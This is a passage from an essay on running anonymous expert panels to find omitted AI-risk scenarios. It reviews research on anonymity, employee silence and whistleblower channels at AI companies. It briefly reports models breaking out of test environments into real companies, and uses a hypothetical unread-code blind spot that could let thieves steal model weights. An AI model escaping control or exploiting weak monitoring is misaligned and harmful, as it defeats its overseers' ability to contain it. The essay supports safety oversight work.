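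To describe a failure scenario, the engineer has to be willing to mention the unread code, and then has to make the effort to explain what the checking model misses, which programs it passes, and how an intruder could get from there to the weights. Anonymity could make her more willing to mention the code but give her less reason to make that effort.

### Ideas and criticism in groups

In the 1980s, researchers began building software for meetings in which each member sits at a terminal and types ideas for the others to read. The software made it easy to study anonymity, because an experimenter could show or hide the author's name beside each comment without changing anything else.

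In *The effects of anonymity on GDSS group process with an idea-generating task*, Jessup, Connolly and Galegher studied anonymity in groups that used a group decision support system (GDSS) to generate ideas. Compared with identified members, anonymous members wrote more comments, were more critical and probing, and were more likely to build on others' proposals.

Connolly, Jessup and Valacich (1990), in *Effects of Anonymity and Evaluative Tone on Idea Generation in Computer-Mediated Groups*, placed an accomplice in each group to type either supportive or critical remarks. Anonymous groups with a critical accomplice produced the largest number of original solutions, and named groups with a supportive accomplice were the happiest. The average quality and rarity of the solutions did not differ between conditions.

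In a search for omitted scenarios, however, the number of rare ideas matters, not the average. If a group produces more ideas and the same proportion are rare, it produces more rare ideas, and the facilitator can discard the rest. By this measure, the experiment favours anonymity if the increase in ideas is reliable.

The increase looks less reliable across the whole literature. *Social processes and group decision making*, a 2000 meta-analysis by Postmes and Lea, combined 12 studies of 332 groups. It measured each effect as a correlation, r, where 0.1 counts as small, 0.3 as medium and 0.5 as large. A positive r means that anonymous groups had more of whatever was being measured.

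| Outcome | Studies | Effect of anonymity (r) | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comments of all kinds | 9 | 0.17 | Yes |
| Critical remarks | 6 | 0.51 | Yes |
| Original solutions | 10 | 0.12 | No |
| Quality of the decision | 8 | −0.02 | No |
| Members' satisfaction | 7 | −0.01 | No |
| Members' rating of effectiveness | 3 | −0.28 | Yes |

Anonymous groups wrote slightly more, and far more of what they wrote was critical, but their decisions were no better. They may have produced a few more original solutions, but the evidence is too weak to be sure.

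The effect of anonymity on critical remarks varied a lot between studies. Postmes and Lea traced much of the variation to whether members of the named groups could see one another and match faces to names. Anonymity had a very large effect (0.68) when they could, but a small effect that could have been due to chance (0.19) when they could not. In one experiment with members in separate places, the anonymous members were less critical than the named ones. Delphi panellists usually answer from their own desks, so a facilitator should expect the smaller effect.

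None of the experimenters recorded what the critical remarks were about. Postmes and Lea suspect that some were complaints about the software. In the three studies that measured both critical remarks and rated effectiveness, the effects on the two had a strong negative correlation (r = −0.97), although three studies are very few for a correlation.

The strongest evidence that anonymity increases the number of ideas comes from an experiment by Cooper and colleagues, in which the "identified" members had only a terminal number beside their comments. Even that apparently held people back. This is a single result, and close to an outlier, but it is a reason for facilitators to hesitate before circulating answers labelled "Expert 4" and "Expert 7". Colleagues who can follow one person's answers through a questionnaire may work out who she is, and she may suspect that they can.

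Most of these groups consisted of people who met for the experiment, typed for 30 or 40 minutes and went home. They had no rank to defer to and would not be together afterwards, when someone might hold a remark against them. The experiments would therefore tend to understate how useful anonymity is in a real organisation. This is a good reason not to treat the null results as final, but it is not evidence that anonymity helps.

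### AI researchers reviewing papers

*A Randomized Controlled Trial on Anonymizing Reviewers to Each Other* (Rastogi, Song and colleagues, 2024) reports a more recent trial involving experts with reputations to protect. It took place within the peer review of the 2022 Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence. Three or four reviewers usually judge each paper. They first write separate reviews, then discuss the paper on a typed forum, and may change their scores. The IDEA protocol follows much the same sequence.

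The researchers randomly assigned papers and reviewers to discussions that either showed or hid reviewers' names, and ended with 289 reviewers in each condition. The meta-reviewer, who oversees a paper's discussion, could see the names in both. Reviewers in the anonymous condition were therefore anonymous to their peers but not to the meta-reviewer, which is similar to the usual arrangement in a Delphi study.

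Anonymous reviewers wrote an average of 0.53 posts per paper, compared with 0.46 for named reviewers, a difference on the edge of statistical significance (p = 0.051). Senior reviewers accounted for nearly all the difference, averaging 0.49 posts when anonymous and 0.40 when named. Graduate students and postdoctoral researchers averaged 0.58 and 0.57, though the increase should have come from them if fear of senior colleagues had been silencing people. Rastogi and colleagues call this surprising and do not explain it. Perhaps professors are more willing to argue, or to risk being wrong, when nobody knows they are professors.

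Anonymity had a clearer effect on whose view prevailed. The researchers took the papers that had both junior and senior reviewers, 242 in each condition, and checked whose original score was closest to the final decision. When names were shown, a senior reviewer was closest for 50% of the papers and a junior reviewer for 25%, and the rest were ties. When names were hidden, the figures were 40% and 29%. The difference was barely statistically significant (p = 0.04). The trial can't show whether the decisions improved, because nobody knows which papers deserved acceptance, and senior reviewers may know more.

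Anonymous posts scored about the same for politeness as named ones (3.73 and 3.71 on a five-point scale, as rated by a language model), although organisers often worry that anonymity will make people rude. In a survey afterwards, anonymous reviewers did not report feeling more comfortable giving their opinions. They averaged 3.85 out of 5, against 4.10 for named reviewers, a difference that could be due to chance. Fewer than a quarter of the reviewers responded, so the survey may have missed those who had felt uncomfortable.

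Reviewers and meta-reviewers nevertheless ranked feeling safe to speak as the most important consideration in deciding whether to hide names, and they slightly preferred hiding them. Twelve of the 167 who answered the question had encountered dishonest behaviour that visible names made possible, usually at another conference. In some of these cases, a reviewer had apparently told a paper's authors who the other reviewers were, and somebody had then pressured those reviewers. Hiding names did not always keep people anonymous. Respondents described well-known researchers who revealed themselves in anonymous discussions to get their way, and a meta-reviewer who disclosed a reviewer's identity to the others.

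The participants in this trial are comparable to members of an AI risk panel, but the opinions they might withhold are less risky to share. Disagreeing with a professor about a paper can be intimidating, though it seldom puts anyone's job at risk. The reviewers also learned whether their discussion would be anonymous only when it began, after they had written their first reviews. The trial therefore did not test whether anonymity affects what people write before discussion, which is when a panellist would first mention a withheld concern.

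### Delphi panels

There appears to be no published trial in which researchers showed names to some Delphi panellists, hid them from others and kept the rest of the procedure the same, though one could well exist in a specialist journal. Experiments within Delphi panels tend to vary the feedback between rounds. *How Delphi studies in the health sciences find consensus* reviews what influences panellists' judgements and groups these influences into the make-up of the panel, the design of the questionnaire, and the design of the process and feedback. The make-up of the panel includes a panellist's own aims in taking part, such as her institution's interests, and anonymity might well alter how freely she pursues them, which would be worth testing.

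Comparisons between Delphi panels and ordinary meetings cannot show whether anonymity increases disclosure, because Delphi panels also use rounds, written answers and controlled feedback, and any of these could explain a better result. Research on meeting software had the same problem. Groups with the software had tended to make better decisions than groups without it, and many people credited anonymity. When Postmes and Lea isolated anonymity, they found that it had no effect on decisions. They think the benefit more likely came from the structure that the software imposed, or from everybody being able to type at once instead of waiting for a turn.

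Much of Delphi's advantage may likewise come from asking people separately, before they have heard anyone else, and might remain even if every answer had a name attached. An organiser who cannot offer credible anonymity should therefore still collect the first answers separately.

Better reporting would at least let researchers compare panels that used different arrangements. *ACcurate COnsensus Reporting Document (ACCORD) explanation and elaboration*, which gives guidance on reporting consensus studies, recommends that organisers state whether they planned anonymity, when it applied, from whom it hid people's identities and how they secured it. In one of its examples, an administrator knows the panellists' identities but hides them from the other researchers and from fellow panellists. In another, which the engineer would have reason to prefer, the voting platform hides voters' identities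 from everyone, including the organisers.

### Why anonymity can help and why it can hurt

Anonymity may increase disclosure by reducing fear of judgement, since a group can punish a member for an unwelcome remark only if it knows who made it. The survey results mostly fit this account. Anonymity made the greatest difference to what people disclosed about things they are ashamed of, such as cheating or seeming weak, and little difference to their complaints about how hard it was to schedule an appointment.

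Deference to rank works differently because it affects listeners as well as the speaker. A junior researcher may keep quiet in front of a famous one, but colleagues may also discount what she says if they know who she is. In the peer review trial, juniors wrote no more when names were hidden, yet their scores were closest to the decision somewhat more often. This suggests that hiding names changed how people read the arguments more than it changed who made them. *The Same Instrument, Differently Tuned?*, a 2026 article on Delphi studies, warns that deference to authority may persist in an anonymous panel if panellists can see one another's institutions. On AI risk, where a few companies employ many of the specialists, a visible affiliation could influence panellists as much as a name.

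However, people may take less care when they aren't accountable for their answers. The main evidence is the accuracy studies by Lelkes and colleagues, which concern complete anonymity. The peer review trial, in which meta-reviewers always knew the reviewers' identities, found no sign of reduced effort. Anonymous reviewers wrote slightly more and rated one another's effort at 3.37 out of 5, against 3.17 among named reviewers, which is no real difference. Perhaps people keep making an effort as long as one person knows who wrote what. If so, hiding names only from peers removes much of the pressure from colleagues without reducing effort much, and care declines only when the facilitator can't see names either. No experiment has compared named responses, anonymity to peers and complete anonymity, so this is an inference from two rather different bodies of work.

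Anonymity may also increase conformity, the opposite of what Delphi's inventors wanted. Postmes and Lea explain that when people can't see one another as individuals, they may think of themselves more as members of a group, and follow its norms more closely if they identify with it. If they reject the norms and obey only because someone is watching, anonymity frees them to stop obeying. An earlier meta-analysis of 60 studies, by Postmes and Spears, found no general tendency for anonymity to weaken social influence, and some signs that it can strengthen it.

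A panel whose members all share one view of AI risk might therefore become more uniform under anonymity, with each member writing what people with that view are supposed to think. But if the norm at the engineer's company is to keep quiet about the code and she disagrees with that norm, anonymity should make it easier for her to speak up.

*Anonymity and consensus in computer-supported group decision making (2000)* argues that anonymity also takes away some of the means of persuading others and makes a discussion harder to coordinate. In its laboratory study, groups had to reach consensus with or without names. The anonymous groups compensated by writing more persuasive messages and finding ways to label one another, and anonymity had no significant effect on how many groups reached consensus.

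Anonymity could seriously weaken a scenario that has only one advocate, because she may be unable to show how she knows about it. "I run the code review, and nobody has read a change since March" is a much stronger statement than "engineers may stop reading code", but it identifies the writer. If she removes the identifying details, her statement looks like a guess to the other panellists. A facilitator who knows who she is can vouch for her knowledge without naming her. Under full anonymity nobody can, so the panellists can judge the scenario only by its reasoning.

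Full anonymity also makes it hard to follow up with respondents. Fear and colleagues point out that named forms let researchers follow the same people over time and avoid counting anyone twice. A Delphi facilitator needs this more than most survey researchers do, because she has to match each panellist's answers across rounds. Technical arrangements can restore some of this contact, but panellists have to do more and trust that the arrangements work.

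### From students' secrets to experts' concerns

The 25% and 74% figures from the cheating experiment should not be applied to engineers, because they come from a small sample of students at a time when few people worried about what a computer could infer from a questionnaire. An engineer also has more to lose than those students did. Her greater fear might increase the benefit of anonymity, since there is more fear to remove, or it might eliminate the benefit if she is frightened enough to assume that no promise of anonymity is reliable. Evidence from workplaces is a better guide to which effect is more common than any experiment on students.

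Ong and Weiss also asked about a problem they already knew existed, because they wanted to count the students who cheated. An expert panel is needed for problems its organiser doesn't yet know to ask about, such as a company where nobody reads the code any more. Survey experiments can show that anonymity makes people more willing to tick a box, but a panellist answering an open question must decide that her worry counts as an answer and then write it out. There is little reason to expect anonymity to have an equally large effect on open questions.

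A panellist's answer may identify her even if the questionnaire is anonymous. Thousands of students could truthfully write "I cheated in an exam", but perhaps four people could write that the checking model passes flawed access-control code and that the engineers have stopped looking at it. The more detailed and useful a failure scenario is, the fewer people could have written it. Somebody therefore has to edit the answers before other panellists or the company see them.

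Anonymous answers may also be exaggerated. Fear and colleagues and Marshall and colleagues both argue that the higher figures obtained under more private conditions are probably more accurate, because nobody gains by inventing symptoms on a form that leads to no treatment. That argument is reasonable for symptoms but much less so for safety concerns, because a panel's findings may influence what a company or a regulator does. A panellist might overstate a danger to win money for her own research, damage a competitor or slow AI development, and anonymity would protect her as well as honest panellists. Another might play dangers down for the opposite reasons.

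In one respect, however, a panel organiser has an easier task than a survey researcher, because the organiser needs only one person to mention the problem. The researcher wants to know how many people have a secret, so every false denial distorts the result. Suppose four panellists know about the unread code and, purely for illustration, each decides independently whether to mention it, with the same probabilities as the cheating students. The chance that at least one speaks is 1 − 0.75⁴, or about 68%, under confidentiality and 1 − 0.26⁴, or more than 99%, under anonymity. If only one panellist knows, the chances are 25% and 74%. Anonymity thus matters most when only one panellist knows about a problem, and inviting several people from the same part of a company can partly substitute for it. Real panellists would not decide independently, since a threat from management would frighten all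 four at once, so inviting several would help less than this calculation implies.

Errors also do less harm while a panel is collecting scenarios than when it is scoring them. A false or careless report takes the facilitator some time to check, and other panellists may spot what is wrong with it, but she cannot check a danger that nobody reports. When the panel estimates likelihoods, a careless number goes straight into the aggregate. By then the panellists are judging a written scenario, which need not be anyone's secret.

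This is an argument for offering different degrees of anonymity at different stages. The organisers could add a fully anonymous channel to the first round, for concerns that a panellist would not share under her name even with the facilitator, and accept that some of what arrives will be vague or wrong. For the other answers and for the scoring, keeping panellists anonymous to each other but not to the facilitator looks like the better choice, because the facilitator can ask questions, match each person's answers across rounds and expect people to take some care. No experimenter has tested the combination, but it avoids relying on one arrangement both to overcome fear and to keep people careful.

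## Whether staff of AI companies and other high-hazard industries report safety concerns

Evidence from workplaces is harder to interpret than the experiments, because employers rarely choose at random who may report anonymously. But it covers what people expect to happen after they speak up, which most of the experiments leave out.

### Why employees keep quiet

For *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* (2003), Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin interviewed 40 people in industries such as consulting and finance. Of these, 85% remembered at least one occasion when they felt unable to raise an important concern with a boss. Some feared retaliation. At least as many feared that people would think badly of them, or expected that speaking up would make no difference. Forty people are too few for precise percentages, but fear of punishment was clearly not the only reason for silence.

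*Implicit Voice Theories* (Detert and Edmondson, 2011) examines unwritten rules about speaking up that people carry from one job to the next. Employees believe, for example, that they should not go over the boss's head, embarrass the boss in public, or raise a problem without solid data or a solution. They may follow these rules even under a manager who has never punished anyone. The rule about solid data could do particular harm on a risk panel. An engineer who suspects that a checking model misses a type of flaw, but has never tested it, may decide she has nothing to report yet. The organisers can easily address this by saying in the invitation that they want unproven suspicions.

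The belief that reporting will change nothing is harder to address than fear. In *Debunking Four Myths About Employee Silence* (2010), Detert, Burris and Harrison reported that employees gave futility as a reason for silence more often than fear. Anonymity can reduce fear, but it doesn't help an engineer who has told her manager twice about a problem with the code and seen no result. It could strengthen her belief that reporting is futile, because somebody who reports anonymously cannot easily ask what happened to the report. To persuade her that a third attempt is worthwhile, the organisers would have to tell her in advance who must respond to each new scenario and by when, and then make sure it happens.

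Staff at AI companies have given another reason for not going public with safety concerns. Gladstone AI, a company that wrote a report on AI risk for the US State Department, spoke to more than 200 experts, including employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic. According to *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought, Report Says* (Perrigo, 2024), many of those who shared concerns expected to lose their influence over later decisions if they went public, and thought they could do more good by staying involved. They did not necessarily fear dismissal.

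These people did talk to Gladstone in private, and it published their concerns without naming them or their companies. One worried that their lab could not contain a highly capable system. Gladstone also reported that many technical staff privately thought their labs' security was too weak to stop a sophisticated attacker from stealing models, which is close to the shared-blind-spot scenario. So some insiders will tell an outside body in confidence what they won't say in public. But Gladstone chose the excerpts to support a case for government action, and they can't show how many of the 200 had such concerns or how many would have given them under their own names.

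### Aviation: a name that is known and then removed

In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood what the controller's clearance allowed them to do. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly survived. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA, and the scenario was missing from TWA's list of dangers.

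The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting programme in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the body that could suspend their licences. In 1976 the space agency NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, took over the collection of reports. Its Aviation Safety Reporting System works in this order:

1. A pilot, controller, mechanic or other worker describes what happened and fills in a strip with their name and contact details.
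2. An analyst reads the report and may telephone the reporter to ask for more detail.
3. NASA returns the strip to the reporter as proof of filing and keeps no record of the name.
4. NASA removes other identifying details, adds the report to a public database and alerts the FAA or others to urgent hazards.

A report to NASA is confidential at first and anonymous afterwards, which avoids much of the trade-off between protecting reporters and being able to question them. The analyst can ask the reporter what she meant before her name is removed, and after that nobody can leak it. Reporters still have to trust NASA for the first few days, and NASA can't ask them about anything that comes up later. Reports of accidents and crimes do not get the same protection.

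The Aviation Safety Reporting System has collected more than two million reports since 1976, and in recent years has received around 100,000 a year. Pilots file partly because of anonymity and public spirit, and partly because the FAA waives the penalty for many unintentional violations if the pilot reports within ten days. No AI company or regulator offers engineers a comparable incentive to report a safeguard they helped to neglect.

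The reports are useful for finding hazards, but NASA warns users of the database that the number of reports about a type of event does not show how often it happens, because reporting is voluntary. This limitation matters less in a search for omitted scenarios, because likelihood can be estimated later.

### Hospitals

Hospital reporting schemes vary more than aviation's, and studies of them seldom change anonymity without changing something else too. Schuerer and colleagues (2006), in *A New Safety Event Reporting System Improves Physician Reporting in the Surgical Intensive Care Unit*, introduced paper cards that staff could fill in anonymously. Reporting rose, notably among doctors, who usually report much less than nurses. But a card at the bedside is also quicker to use than an online form, so anonymity may have contributed little to the increase.

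*Attitudes and Barriers to Incident Reporting* (Evans et al., 2006) surveyed doctors and nurses in South Australia about what stopped them from reporting incidents. The most common answer in both professions, given by around 60%, was that they never got feedback. Lack of time was also a common complaint, especially when forms were long. This fits fairly well with research on people staying silent because they think reporting is futile, and making the forms anonymous would not address the lack of feedback.

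Hospitals also have trouble following up anonymous reports. If a nurse writes "wrong dose given, patient fine" and leaves no name, the safety team may never find out which pump or label caused the mistake.

### Whether recipients discount anonymous reports

Even a complete report may do little good if the people who receive it do not take it seriously. Hunton and Rose (2011) tested this in *Effects of Anonymous Whistle-Blowing and Perceived Reputation Threats on Investigations of Whistle-Blowing Allegations by Audit Committee Members*. Directors who oversee companies' accounts read an allegation of wrongdoing from either a named or an anonymous employee. The directors found the anonymous allegation less credible and would have spent less on investigating it. They also found allegations less credible when these threatened their own reputations.

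Figures from real hotlines are consistent with this. NAVEX, a company that runs reporting lines for other companies, has found for years that investigators confirm a smaller share of anonymous reports than of named ones. That could mean that anonymous reports are more often false, that investigators try less hard to confirm them, or that investigators can't ask the reporter where to look. Each explanation calls for a different remedy, and the confirmation rate doesn't show which is right. Investigators still confirm many anonymous reports, so a company that ignored them all would lose useful information.

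Both findings concern accusations, mostly of fraud or misconduct by particular people, whereas a failure scenario need not accuse anybody. A facilitator can limit the discount by separating a scenario's general mechanism from its factual claim. Any specialist can assess the mechanism, for example that two models trained on the same data may miss the same flaw. Somebody at the company has to check the factual claim, for example that the engineers have stopped reading the code.

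### Agreements that penalised criticism

AI staff have had reason to fear speaking up. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, the company asked him to sign an agreement never to disparage it. He refused, which put about $2 million of his shares at risk. AIWI, a nonprofit that campaigns to protect people who report problems at AI companies, says this was 85% of his family's net worth at the time. OpenAI backed down after press coverage (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*). It is hard to know how many others signed and kept quiet, because saying so might have broken the agreement.

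In June 2024, Kokotajlo and twelve other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They wrote that confidentiality agreements "block us from voicing our concerns", and that whistleblower laws did not help because they cover illegal acts and many of the risks were not yet illegal. They asked companies to stop enforcing agreements that forbid criticism about risks, and to give staff a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.

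Six of the letter's thirteen signatories withheld their names, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. Of the seven who gave their names, six had left the company they were known for criticising and one worked at Google DeepMind. The thirteen are not a representative sample, but this split is what one would expect if people with a job to lose valued anonymity most. The missing names do not seem to have stopped the letter from getting attention. The named signatories could vouch for the others, much as a facilitator can vouch for an anonymous panellist.

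OpenAI has since changed its terms. In answers to a survey for the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025), the company said it had no non-disparagement clauses except those agreed by both sides in specific cases. It still had confidentiality clauses that could limit some public statements, with exceptions for reports inside the company and to regulators. An OpenAI employee who joined an outside panel would need to know whether these exceptions cover what she says there, since an independent facilitator is neither her employer nor a regulator.

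Staff who raise safety concerns can still be fired, and their colleagues often can't tell why. In January 2026 OpenAI fired a safety executive who had recently objected to a product launch and raised concerns about children's safety. The company said the dismissal had nothing to do with her concerns and accused her of discriminating against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues argue that because retaliation is so hard to prove, such a case is a message to everyone who still works there. That seems right whichever account is true, since staff deciding whether to speak up see only that she raised concerns and was then fired.

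### Anonymous channels inside companies

By November 2025, most of the leading companies said they accepted anonymous reports. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind told the Future of Life Institute that they used technical measures, such as an encrypted system or an anonymous hotline, to protect the identity of the person reporting. xAI said it allowed anonymous reports but did not specify any such measures. Three of the four said their policies covered credible safety concerns even when no rule had been broken.

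Of the three companies that answered a question about deadlines, two had none for acknowledging a report, updating the reporter or finishing an investigation. These companies had addressed the fear of reporting, at least on paper, but had promised nothing that would reassure someone who thinks reporting is pointless. The companies were also describing their own policies, and nobody has tested how well the technical measures would protect a reporter's identity from an employer who tried to uncover it.

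The late 2025 Transformer article *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* adds that reports at OpenAI go through the legal team, which would also defend the company in court. The journalist who wrote it has worked with many whistleblowers and writes that nearly all of them tried an official channel without success before approaching the press. This is weak evidence of how often such channels fail, because people who were satisfied with them would have no reason to call a journalist. It does suggest that people who eventually speak in public have usually raised their concerns with the company first.

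### California's SB 53

SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier AI, requires large developers to provide "a reasonable internal process through which a covered employee may anonymously disclose information". Each month, the developer must tell the person who made a report how the investigation is going and what the company has done in response. It must also share reports and responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter, but it does not have to share a report with an officer or director accused in it.

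The monthly update is the most promising part because it addresses the belief that reporting is pointless as well as the fear of reporting. It also requires the company to find a way to reach someone it cannot identify. The quarterly report to directors should make it harder for a middle manager to suppress an awkward concern.

The channel is only for "covered employees", meaning those "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that this could include everybody who works on information security, or only a few members of a safety team, and that a court may have to decide. Contractors are excluded, although companies often hire them to test models for dangerous behaviour. Only developers that have annual revenue above $500 million and have trained a model with very large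 amounts of computing power must provide the channel. As of January 2026, OpenAI was the only company the institute's analysts could identify that publicly met both conditions.

The law covers employee reports of a specific and substantial danger from a "catastrophic risk", which means a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The incident must involve a model that helps to create a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes its developer's or user's control.

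The engineer may qualify if she fears that thieves would use the stolen model to help them make a biological weapon, but probably not if she fears that they would direct it to break into banks, because humans would be in charge of that attack. She has a simpler route if the company's published safety framework promises that engineers will review such code, because breaking that promise would itself violate the law. She could report that violation without estimating how many people might die.

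She might also not be protected from retaliation. She can use the channel if she believes in good faith that there is a danger, but the ban on retaliation covers her only if she has "reasonable cause to believe" there is one. The Institute for Law & AI notes that an honest reporter without reasonable cause would have no claim under that provision if the company identified and punished her. The company could well identify her if only a few people could have written the report. The state can fine the company at most $10,000 per violation for retaliation, which is trivial for a company of this size, though she could also sue for damages if her claim qualified.

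Congress has considered broader protection. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would cover reports of substantial and specific dangers without SB 53's threshold of 50 casualties. In June 2026 he and Senator Chris Coons proposed adding a similar text, which would also cover contractors, to the annual defence bill. Neither had become law when Sayidali and colleagues wrote in August. They support the bills and want them strengthened, and Koch founded AIWI, so they are not neutral. However, their description of the gap in existing law matches the Institute's.

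### The EU's channel

The European Commission's AI Office opened a reporting tool at the end of November 2025. As Pingen (2026) explains in *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, employees, contractors, shareholders and members of management bodies can use it to report suspected breaches of the AI Act. It is open to more people than California's channel, and reports go to a regulator instead of the employer.

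A reporter can stay anonymous and still answer questions. According to the European Commission's page *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, the tool gives each reporter a secure inbox where officials can send follow-up questions and updates on the report's progress. If the reporter logs in again, officials can get much of what NASA gets from its telephone calls, and nobody has to learn the reporter's name. An official could ask the engineer which team has stopped reading the code and since when, and she could decline to answer if she thought the details would identify her.

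Members of the public, by contrast, must identify themselves when they use the Commission's separate complaints form. Officials need names and contact details to assess a complaint properly, according to the European Commission's *AI Act complaints tool*. They evidently accept that drawback of anonymity for insiders, who have more to fear and usually know more.

Digital Watch's *EU unveils AI whistleblower tool* reported at the launch that legal protection against retaliation would apply only from August 2026. For the tool's first eight months, people who used it relied mainly on encryption and their own care in describing the problem. A low number of early reports would therefore not show that staff had few concerns.

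No such count seems to be public for this channel or the others. As of late 2025, OpenAI had not committed to publishing how many reports it received or how it resolved them, and it was unclear whether Anthropic would. Starting in 2027, California's Attorney General must publish a yearly summary of the reports from covered employees that the office has reviewed. The summary will exclude reports that stay inside a company, including those made only through the anonymous internal channel.

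### Warnings under people's own names

Fear has not stopped some AI company staff from raising safety concerns publicly. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had worked on training AI models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned and wrote that "neither company is acting responsibly". *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reports that two Anthropic employees then supported parts of his warning under their own names. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science team, put the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years above 10% and said the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another research team there, wrote that researchers had no reliable way to align AI systems, and that more senior employees were more worried.

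By July, more than 1,300 employees of AI companies had signed a letter asking for tools to deliberately slow automated AI development. A 2024 letter had thirteen signatories, six of them anonymous. The increase looks like a large change in what people feel able to say, but the numbers are hard to compare because the letters asked for different things and signing is less risky as one of 1,300 people.

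These warnings also differ from the disclosures a risk panel needs. Hubinger and Marks hold senior posts at a company that has long presented itself as worried about AI, so saying that AI is dangerous does not break its norms as it might elsewhere. Their concerns are also general, and another expert's estimate of the risk of extinction would add little to a register that already lists loss of control. Marks did mention a specific failure, in which models broke out of test environments and into real companies, but the incidents were already public.

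The engineer's information is specific, embarrassing to her team and useful to thieves. She could not responsibly post it online even if she had nothing to fear. The public warnings are therefore little evidence that staff are also reporting problems like hers. They do show that an organiser can recruit some well-informed insiders who are willing to criticise their industry openly, and that not every insider needs full anonymity before speaking.

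### What nobody has measured

No published study shows how many more safety concerns AI staff disclose when they are anonymous. AIWI is running a survey with Coventry University that asks staff of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, what concerns they might raise, what stops them and which channels they know of. The results should help show whether fear or a sense that reporting is futile is the bigger obstacle. But the survey offers anonymity to everyone, so it has no comparison group and cannot show what anonymity adds. The survey page also promises "no metadata collection", then explains that the team monitors metadata on how people complete the survey to detect impostors. The two statements may be compatible if the metadata identify nobody, but the apparent contradiction could reasonably lead a nervous respondent to abandon the survey.

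Figures on the use of anonymous channels would not settle the question either. If a company received 40 anonymous reports in a year, some would come from people who would otherwise have signed their names, some would repeat one another, and some would be wrong. Researchers need to know how many distinct, genuine concerns nobody would have raised without anonymity. To estimate this, they could ask staff the same open questions about safety, randomly promising some confidentiality and others full anonymity. Independent reviewers would then check the concerns and count the distinct ones from each group. The study would probably need several companies to cooperate, because even a large company has a limited number of people who know about any one safeguard.

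An organiser can't predict how many extra scenarios an anonymous channel will bring in until someone runs it. If no reports arrive, the organiser should ask whether staff knew about the channel, trusted it and expected an answer before concluding that they had nothing to report.

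## Choosing the panel and protecting its members' identities

Organisers should plan recruitment and identity protection together, because the rare knowledge they want in panellists also makes those panellists easy to recognise.

### Who to invite

A panel searching for omissions needs people who see different parts of a failure. In the case of the shared blind spot, they might contribute the following:

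| Group | What they tend to know | What they might add |
|---|---|---|
| Company insiders | How safeguards work in practice | Nobody reads the code that the checking model passes |
| Outside AI researchers | How models fail in general | Models trained on similar data may miss the same flaws |
| Safety engineers from other industries | How backups fail together | Two checks with the same weakness are little better than one |
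| People who operate the systems | Shortcuts and workarounds | The checking model raises so many false alarms that staff click past them |
| People likely to be harmed | What the harm would be like | Fraudsters with a stolen model would go after the customers of small banks |

There is some evidence that these groups worry about different things. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović et al., 2025) compares the risks that developers describe in model cards on the model-sharing site Hugging Face with the risks that researchers describe in the MIT repository and the harms in the AI Incident Database, which collects news reports.

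| Share of all entries | Developers | Researchers | Incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Overreliance and loss of human agency | 0.6% | 7% | 2% |

The developers' figures are shaky because 96% of the cards' risk sections were exact copies of others, and the comparison counts the copies. The incident data include only incidents that journalists chose to cover. Rao and colleagues call malicious use a blind spot of both groups, though on these figures the researchers' share is close to that of the incidents. Still, a panel of developers alone would probably say little about fraud. Rao and colleagues also list people whom none of the three sources represents well, including users, affected communities, and specialists in healthcare, finance and energy.

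Users have blind spots too. In *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026) showed 960 US adults scenarios about a fictional chatbot. Most knew about failures that appear in a model's output, such as invented facts, but many were unaware of failures that start earlier, for instance in how developers collect data. Users are therefore unlikely to suggest failures in the shared blind spot, but they may well know what happens when a customer relies on a wrong answer.

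Some health researchers already include patients and the relatives who care for them on Delphi panels. *The participation of lifeworld experts in Delphi processes* warns that members of a more mixed panel differ more in their personal and cultural circumstances, which shape their judgements. This variation could make an average score hard to interpret, but it matters much less when the panel is only collecting scenarios. Organisers could therefore ask every member for scenarios and ask only those with the relevant knowledge to estimate technical probabilities.

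### Variety over seniority

Experts' reputations can be a poor guide to their performance, though organisers are often tempted to fill a panel with famous names. In *Expert Status and Performance*, Burgman, McBride and colleagues (2011) asked experts to predict how well they and their peers would do on test questions. The experts largely agreed on the rankings, but the rankings were a poor guide to actual performance. Burgman and colleagues recommend broadly defined groups of experts.

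Those questions had known answers, so the result is more about estimating than searching. Research on software analysts, who interview clients to find out what a new system must do, is closer to the panel's task. In *Visibility of Domain Elements in the Elicitation Process*, Aranda, Dieste and Juristo (2024) studied which parts of a client's problem 134 analysts noticed. Neither the analysts' experience nor their familiarity with the subject made a significant difference. Aranda and colleagues also point out that two analysts who each find 40% of what matters will together find 40% if they notice the same things, and up to 80% if they notice different things.

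Other results are mixed. *Effect of Requirements Analyst Experience on Elicitation Effectiveness* (2024) describes experiments in which Niknafs and Berry asked groups of three people to brainstorm software requirements. In the first experiment, the more experienced groups tended to produce fewer ideas. When they added the data from a second experiment, experience with requirements helped.

An organiser could reasonably use a broad panel to find scenarios but, when scoring them, give more weight to members with a good record of estimation. *Multiple Experts vs. Multiple Methods* found that averaged estimates improved most when the researchers kept only the experts who did well individually.

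### Who accepts the invitation

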